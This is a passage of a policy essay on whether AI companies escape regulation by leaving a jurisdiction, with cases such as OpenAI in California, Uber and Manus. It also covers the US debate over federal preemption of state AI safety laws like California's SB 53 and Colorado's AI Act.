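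Companies can still exit by withholding a product. In July 2024 Meta told the news site Axios that it would not release its coming models for images and text in the EU, and blamed unpredictable regulation. It objected mainly to data protection law rather than the AI Act. Companies also withdraw products at home. *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Alibaba pulled user-created AI companions from their apps before Chinese rules on humanlike AI took effect on 15 July 2026. Both companies stayed in China and removed only that feature.

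Such a withdrawal hurts people who liked the product, and their complaints may lead the government to soften the rule. The withdrawal may also be what the government wanted. But keeping a model off the market protects people only from harm caused by its use there. If someone abroad uses the same model to attack a hospital's computers, keeping it off the local market does not protect the hospital.

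### OpenAI's threat to leave California

OpenAI's dispute with California shows how a threat to leave can work, although it concerned charity law rather than an AI safety law. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and wanted to restructure so that investors could own shares, and $19 billion of funding depended on the change. The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal* repeats the Journal's report that executives had discussed leaving if the state obstructed the plan. Hoodline's *OpenAI Denies WSJ Claim Executives Weighed California Exit Amid Regulatory Heat* (2025) quotes OpenAI's reply that it was proud to be Californian and had "no plans to leave".

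Moving its headquarters would not have freed OpenAI from state oversight. The company was registered in Delaware, whose attorney general also reviewed the recapitalization plan (Delaware News, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). California's authority came from the nonprofit's activities and assets in the state, and California law also covers charities registered elsewhere that do business or hold assets there.

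The company eventually dropped the threat. According to Asianet Newsable's summary of another Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI spent months presenting itself as the heart of California's economy, a hint at the jobs the state might lose. Altman then told Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, that OpenAI would neither leave nor sue if he blocked the plan. Bonta had been ready to sue but settled.

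California Attorney General Bonta's office announced that OpenAI would remain in the state, according to MLex's *California AG won't oppose OpenAI's recapitalization* (2025). But in the agreement that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with the company on 27 October, OpenAI promises to keep its headquarters in California only subject to its directors' legal duties and the nonprofit's ability to pursue its mission. The nonprofit must also give at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to moving the headquarters. This requirement gives the attorney general time to respond but not the power to veto the move.

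California still got a lot from the agreement. It confirms that the nonprofit's safety committee can halt the release of a model, and it stays in force until both sides agree in writing to end it, so OpenAI could not cancel its promises by moving. Nobody outside the talks can tell whether Bonta would have demanded more if OpenAI had never hinted at leaving.

### Companies that did move

No leading AI developer appears to have moved its headquarters to escape an AI safety law. The clearest case of exit from an AI rule is Uber's. In December 2016 it began testing self-driving cars in San Francisco without the permit that California required. The state revoked the cars' registrations, and Uber sent them to Arizona, whose governor publicly welcomed them. Three months later Uber obtained the permit and returned to California. It also kept testing in Arizona until March 2018, when one of its cars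 killed a pedestrian and the state suspended the tests.

Uber could leave so easily because the rule covered only the testing of self-driving cars on Californian roads. It could move the tests and keep its much larger business of ordinary rides in the state. Much of the danger moved with the cars, which gave Arizona a reason to act after the death. A state that hosted the developer of a dangerous AI model might have no such reason, because the victims could all live elsewhere.

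Manus, a Chinese startup that makes AI agents, tried a more complete move. *China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal* (Gordon, 2026) recounts how the startup announced in July 2025 that it had moved from Beijing to Singapore. In December Meta announced that it was buying Manus, which planned to close its Chinese operations. Chinese officials objected that Manus still relied on Chinese talent and technology.

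In March 2026, Chinese authorities summoned two of Manus's founders, who lived in Singapore, to a meeting in Beijing and told them they could not leave China, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). On 27 April, the government blocked the sale of Manus and ordered the two companies to undo it. Manus said in *A Note to Our Users* (2026) on 11 August that it would soon be independent again, and announced on 1 September that it was.

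There is little sign that Manus moved to escape AI safety rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *'Independent company': Manus leaves Meta after China block*, attributes the move to the search for foreign capital. Gordon adds that it may have been a response to American limits on investment in Chinese AI and on the sale of advanced chips. The case therefore offers little evidence on whether strict safety rules drive companies out, but it shows that a government can keep power over a company that has formally left if its founders have to return or its technology was developed in that country.

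China has since tightened its control over such moves. Lim and Loo (2026), in *China's new investment rules impact overseas expansion*, describe rules in force since 1 July that let officials supervise an overseas investment from start to finish. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that on 16 October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, but left out access through apps, websites and APIs. Under that proposal, a Chinese developer could serve foreign customers from China more easily than it could take its technology abroad. Gordon expects some founders to respond by starting their companies overseas, so that they have nothing in China for the government to keep there.

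### What crypto companies did

Evidence from a larger number of companies comes from the crypto industry. In July 2017 the SEC concluded that the digital tokens sold by one crypto project were securities, which implied that many other token sales also had to follow securities law. Sharma, Bhatt and Giri (2026), in *Regulatory Migration to Europe*, examined whether such sales then shifted to Europe. They counted monthly token sales in eight world regions from 2014 to 2021 and compared the increase in Europe after July 2017 with the average increase elsewhere.

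Monthly sales in Europe rose from 2.60 to 18.67, while the average across the other seven regions rose from 0.49 to 2.68. The study's main result is the difference between these two increases, 13.88 extra sales a month. It falls to 5.66 without Switzerland, Britain, Malta and three other crypto centres.

The main figure overstates the shift. The whole market was growing quickly, and Europe started with many more sales than the average region, so the gap would have widened even if every region had grown at the same rate. If Europe had grown only as fast as the other regions combined, the same calculation would still have given about 9.3 extra sales a month. Europe's share of all sales rose from 43 to 50 percent. Sharma and colleagues did find a European increase in models that compare percentage growth, so market-wide growth does not explain the whole shift.

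It is less clear that companies left the United States. When Sharma and colleagues ran the same test on North America, they found a slightly positive estimate rather than a fall. New projects may simply have chosen Europe. The data record where a company registered, when that is known, so some "moves" may have involved only paperwork. Sharma and colleagues do not strongly claim that the SEC caused the change.

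AI developers would find it harder to do the same. A token seller needed little more than a legal entity and a website, and could still raise money elsewhere after turning away American buyers. A leading AI company needs scarce engineers, chips, electricity and paying customers, and many of those customers live in places with strict rules. A small developer that gives its model away online is much more like a token seller.

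### Where the data centres go

Towns compete more directly for data centres than for any other part of the AI industry. A developer that has not yet chosen a site can play towns off against each other, and most of its customers will never know which one it picked. The residents who would hear the noise can weigh it against the jobs and tax revenue, much as in Oates and Schwab's model. They can also vote on data centres, as American communities did in local ballots in November 2026. But a data centre's demand for power can raise electricity bills well beyond the town, for people who have no vote on it.

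After construction, a company can't move the building or its power connection, so the town can tighten its noise limits with less fear of losing the site. The company knows this in advance and may ask for long-term guarantees before it builds. It also has to replace its chips every few years, and each time it can install the new ones somewhere else.

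## Whether American states should compete over AI law

If AI companies could easily escape a state's laws, the state would be under pressure to weaken them. But the more prominent complaint in Washington is that companies can't escape, because a large state such as California can write rules that bind the whole industry. The usual proposal is preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same matter. Congress has considered several ways to preempt state AI laws, but had enacted none by early December 2026.

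### From a ban on state laws to a federal floor

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing almost any state or local law aimed at AI. According to *AI Federalism* (Bullock 2025), the ban's supporters then cut the period to five years, exempted general laws that also cover AI, and tied the ban to federal broadband money. The ban would not have replaced state laws with federal rules. Seventeen Republican governors objected, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. In November Republicans tried to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill, and failed again.

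President Trump then acted without Congress. In Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025, he told the attorney general to set up a team of lawyers solely to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The order also cut off part of a federal broadband fund from any state whose AI laws count as "onerous". It is in force, but it instructs federal officials and does not cancel any state law.

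Two later steps are only proposals. In March 2026 the White House called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in a published framework. On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, invited comments on a draft policy statement that federal regulation overrides a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft Great American AI Act. It combined safety duties for developers of the most powerful models with a three-year ban on state laws about AI development. Their FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, instead limited the ban by subject, barring states from adding duties for developers on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office names the laws of California, New York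 and Illinois as the ban's targets. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that senators were drafting a bill that would also override state laws. In October, Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that this bill would also have overridden some state laws, and that the company promised to rewrite that wording after criticism.

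Two proposals on 19 November took the opposite approach. Trahan called for the FRONTIER Act to override only state laws weaker than its own rules. Three other members of Congress, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline for a SAFE AI Act. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), describes the act as "a floor – not a ceiling". This arrangement, called floor preemption, leaves stricter state rules in force.

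Democrats are set to control both chambers of Congress from January, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). That should help supporters of a floor, but they would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto.

### The case for each arrangement

The best argument for a single national rule is that a chatbot is the same product in Ohio as in Oregon. Developers spend heavily to build a model and little to serve each extra customer, so separate state rules add cost without fitting the product to local needs. In testimony for the House hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, Thierer (2025), by then at the R Street Institute, added that state officials lack the technical expertise and classified intelligence to judge the most powerful models. He would let states keep using ordinary law against harmful uses of AI and deciding how their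 own police and schools use it. The White House wants the national rule to be light as well as uniform, though someone could favour one without the other.

Supporters of state authority reply that Congress has had years to act and has done very little. Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, argue that states can act faster and know their residents better. The view has support in both parties. In June 2026, 104 Democratic state legislators, 98 Republicans and one independent asked Congress to remove preemption from the Obernolte-Trahan draft, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). EPIC, a privacy group, makes a narrower legal argument that the president and the FTC cannot override state laws on their own. This argument is strong against an executive order or a policy statement,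 but it does not apply to a law passed by Congress.

A federal floor would give people in every state some protection and prevent states from attracting developers by offering less. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked the Senate for one in September. But companies would still face different rules, since any state could go further, and someone would have to decide which laws were stricter. That would be unclear if, for example, federal law required reports on all serious incidents within three days, while a state required them within one day but only after a death.

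Limiting federal override of state law by time or subject suits people who think it is too early to settle the matter. Bullock points out that nobody could have sensibly divided power over electricity between Washington and the states ten years after its invention. Local, state and federal authorities worked out the division over decades, as problems appeared. He therefore argues that Congress should override only narrow kinds of state law, and only where it has decided on a policy of its own.

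By that standard, the June draft went too far. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal safety framework yet proposed but "net-negative as written", because it would override so much state law. Sources disagreed about its reach. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that it would leave the main state laws on powerful models alone, while the law firm DLA Piper, in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), thought it could override all three. According to Trahan's office, the July version was narrow enough to win over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the draft.

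### Whether state laws stay within the state

A state law's reach depends on what it regulates. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the duties California imposes, and *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes those in Texas.

| State law | Who has duties | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models, above all the largest companies | Publish a plan for reducing catastrophic risks; report serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
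| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of the most powerful models | Publish a safety plan; report serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Texas, HB 149 | People and companies that build or use AI in Texas, and state agencies | Do not intentionally use AI to violate constitutional rights or to discriminate illegally; agencies must disclose their use of AI |

The Texas law mostly affects Texas, but the California and New York laws have effects well beyond their own states. A developer writes one safety plan for a model and publishes it to everyone, so a reader in Dallas sees what California required. A company that must report to New York within 72 hours can easily report to California at the same time. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) therefore treats California's decisions about how to apply SB 53 as important for the rest of the country and the world.

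Thierer objects to one or two large states deciding policy for everyone. He is right that the effect is lopsided. A state can add stricter rules for developers but gains little by passing looser ones, because the companies will follow California's anyway.

A state rule that imposes most of its costs on outsiders can harm or help the country, depending on how much outsiders benefit. Suppose a rule costs developers 20, of which 2 falls on the state's residents, and protects those residents from harm worth 5. The state gains 3. If nobody elsewhere benefits, the country loses 15, but if the rule also prevents harm worth 30 in other states, the country gains 15. Thierer stresses the costs that a state imposes on outsiders, but outsiders could also get most of the benefit of a rule against catastrophic risk, so neither side can settle the matter by pointing to spillovers alone.

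Congress has overruled a single state before. In 2014 Vermont passed a law requiring labels on genetically modified food, and less than a month after it took effect President Obama signed a bill replacing it with a much weaker federal standard. Fu and Phillips-Robins, who studied how Congress divided power over earlier technologies, conclude that overruling a state in this way makes sense only if its rule is unusual, badly flawed, and likely to become the national standard. In Vermont's case, experts broadly agreed that genetically modified food posed no extra risk, and about half the states had similar labelling measures pending.

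SB 53 meets the last condition but not the first two. New York and Illinois have passed laws on the same matters, as AEI recounts, and the FRONTIER Act would also require safety plans and incident reports. The Act's sponsors evidently don't think California's duties are a mistake, but want the federal government to impose them instead.

### What states learn from one another

Supporters of letting states differ often call them "laboratories of democracy", where one state tries a rule and others copy it if it works. States have copied one another's AI laws, and OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* welcomes the laws in California, New York and Illinois as steps towards a common national baseline. But the states don't seem to have waited for results. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, before California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026.

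States have also rejected AI rules before seeing how they work in practice. In 2025, Virginia's governor vetoed a bill like Colorado's, and Texas lawmakers cut theirs down before passing it. They may have learned from Colorado's political troubles, but they could not have learned from the law's effects because it had not yet applied to anyone.

Even patient lawmakers would find some of these rules hard to judge. SB 53 concerns disasters that could kill more than fifty people or cause more than a billion dollars in damage. A state that goes five years without one has learned almost nothing about whether its law works. And if developers follow California's rule everywhere, lawmakers have no unaffected state to use for comparison.

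States can learn more about narrower matters, such as whether companies report incidents honestly or what an audit costs. Illinois is the only state that requires outside audits, according to DLA Piper. If Illinois auditors find faults that companies left out of their own published plans, other states will have a good reason to copy the requirement. A federal law that barred states from adding audit rules would stop further such trials, although the FRONTIER Act would replace them with a national audit requirement.

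State rules that apply to users of AI offer better comparisons, because behaviour can differ from state to state under them and researchers could in principle compare the results. New York University's Center on Tech Policy, cited by Fu and Phillips-Robins, counted 107 AI laws passed by 41 states in 2024. Twenty-two states banned AI-made sexual images of children or of people who had not consented, and seventeen restricted AI in political advertising or required its disclosure.

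### How Colorado gave way

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was the broadest AI law any state had passed. It covered systems used in important decisions about people, including those on jobs, housing, health care and education. Developers would have had to document their systems and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and the Act also called for bias assessments. It would have placed duties on developers before anyone used their software, whereas ordinary discrimination law usually applies after someone has been harmed, and mainly to the employer or landlord.

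Governor Jared Polis had doubts when he signed the Act. In 2025 he supported the proposed federal ban on state AI laws, and that August he called a special session to amend Colorado's. Lawmakers could not agree on changes but delayed the Act's start to 30 June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department later sued. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Polis signed a replacement focused on notifying people about the use of AI. EPIC complained that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

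Exit can explain little of this directly. The Act covered developers that did business in Colorado, so a company could not have escaped it by moving its office out of Denver. A company could still have withdrawn its product, or a startup could have chosen another state, and Polis warned that a patchwork of state laws would hold back innovation. Fear that companies might go elsewhere may therefore have strengthened the lobbying.

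Complaints about the law started Colorado's retreat. The governor's doubts and the delay came before the lawsuits, though the lawsuits may explain how the retreat ended. By the spring of 2026, the state faced a court fight with the federal government over a law that its own governor disliked, with only weeks left before the law took effect. The suits probably hastened the retreat, but nobody can say how much of the law legislators would have kept without them. Lobbying and lawsuits are both forms of voice, so opponents weakened the law without having to leave.

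Because Colorado's original Act never took effect, nobody learned from the experiment whether the law would have reduced discrimination or what it would have cost.

### What differing rules cost

The claim that a patchwork of laws is expensive rests on little measurement. Thierer's testimony cites two articles by the policy researcher Will Rinehart on the cost of AI legislation but gives no figure. It also warns of more than 1,000 pending AI bills. Bullock answers that most such bills never become law, and that the state laws then in effect put no significant burden on developers. Sanders and Schneier say the complaint about a patchwork "rings hollow", but they give no estimate either.

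Any estimate would have to separate the cost of the rules from the cost of the differences between them. For example, a company might spend $1 million on a safety plan for California and another $100,000 adapting it for each of two other states, for a total of $1.2 million. A federal rule with the same duties would save it $200,000. A ban on state rules with no federal replacement would save the full $1.2 million, but $1 million of that would come from removing the safety requirement itself. An industry study that reported only the larger saving would greatly exaggerate the case for uniformity.

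Differences between state laws matter more when two states impose incompatible requirements, or when many states define the same term differently. As Thierer says, small companies suffer most because they have fewer lawyers. This objection is stronger against laws like Colorado's, which could reach many ordinary software makers, than against SB 53, which reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

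Earlier industries tolerated some variation in state rules. When California limited car emissions in the 1960s, carmakers first argued that the state was a special case. They called for a national standard only after New York and Pennsylvania began considering their own rules. In 1967 Congress overrode state emissions rules but let California seek a waiver. Fu and Phillips-Robins write that the industry learned it could live with two standards but not more.

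They concluded in September 2025 that conflicting state rules on AI development were a plausible threat that had not yet arrived. Their main conclusion still looks sound because, although states have since passed more laws, the three on the most powerful models are broadly similar and Colorado has retreated.

### What would remain without state law

If Congress barred state AI laws and put nothing in their place, general state laws against fraud, discrimination and unsafe products could still apply to AI, provided that Congress exempted them from the ban. The attorney general of Massachusetts said in 2024 that existing consumer protection, discrimination and data security laws apply to AI. But these laws mostly work after harm has occurred. They would not require a developer to publish a safety plan or report that it had lost control of a model, and a lawsuit is a poor remedy for a disaster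 too large for the company to pay for.

If Congress overrode state AI laws, the remaining federal oversight would be largely voluntary. In June 2026 Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of the most powerful new models, Mollenkamp reported. A company that declined a review would face no penalty under the overridden state laws.

Congress has rarely left so complete a gap. Fu and Phillips-Robins found that it has typically replaced the state laws it overrode with a federal rule, and they note that the Supreme Court does not let Congress bar state laws in a field unless it also regulates private conduct there. In 1978, Congress did deregulate airlines while barring states from regulating their "rates, routes, or services". But as Bullock observes, that law left states free to regulate many other matters, including airport zoning and liability for damaged luggage.

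The law on nutrition labels suggests a workable compromise. When many states began considering their own labelling laws in the late 1980s, food companies asked for a national rule. Congress wrote a strict one that states could enforce but not change. The FRONTIER Act similarly lets state attorneys general seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

Its original version could still leave a gap. It covers only developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a Commerce Department official could raise that threshold. A developer that fell below the new threshold would no longer have federal duties, and a state might not be allowed to impose its own in their place, as it could if federal law set only a minimum standard.

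A single federal regulator might not please the companies that want one. Critics accuse both the Food and Drug Administration and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of slowing innovation with heavy requirements, and no company can avoid either agency by moving to another state.

### How little of this is Tiebout competition

Tiebout thought his argument applied to states "with less force" than to towns, and it hardly applies to AI law at all. People choose a state for work, family, housing and weather. California's safety rules also affect people in other states, which violates Tiebout's assumption of no spillovers. A Texan who likes the rules has no reason to move for them, because the developer's published plan is available in both states, and a Californian who dislikes them would not escape their effect on the model by moving to Texas.

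Companies can't choose among state AI laws by moving their headquarters, because most of these laws apply to any company that serves customers in the state. States compete for influence over which law other states copy and which law companies treat as the national standard. California's many customers give it a great advantage, but the size of its market doesn't show that Californians or anyone else prefer its rules.

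Tiebout's model fits better where a state or town decides how its own institutions use AI. A school district that buys AI tutors, or a police force that uses face recognition, mainly affects the people who live there. Parents already move house for schools, and some might start to compare how schools use AI. Thierer and his opponents largely agree that states should keep these decisions. They disagree mainly about state regulation of the developers of powerful models, where moving house makes the least difference.
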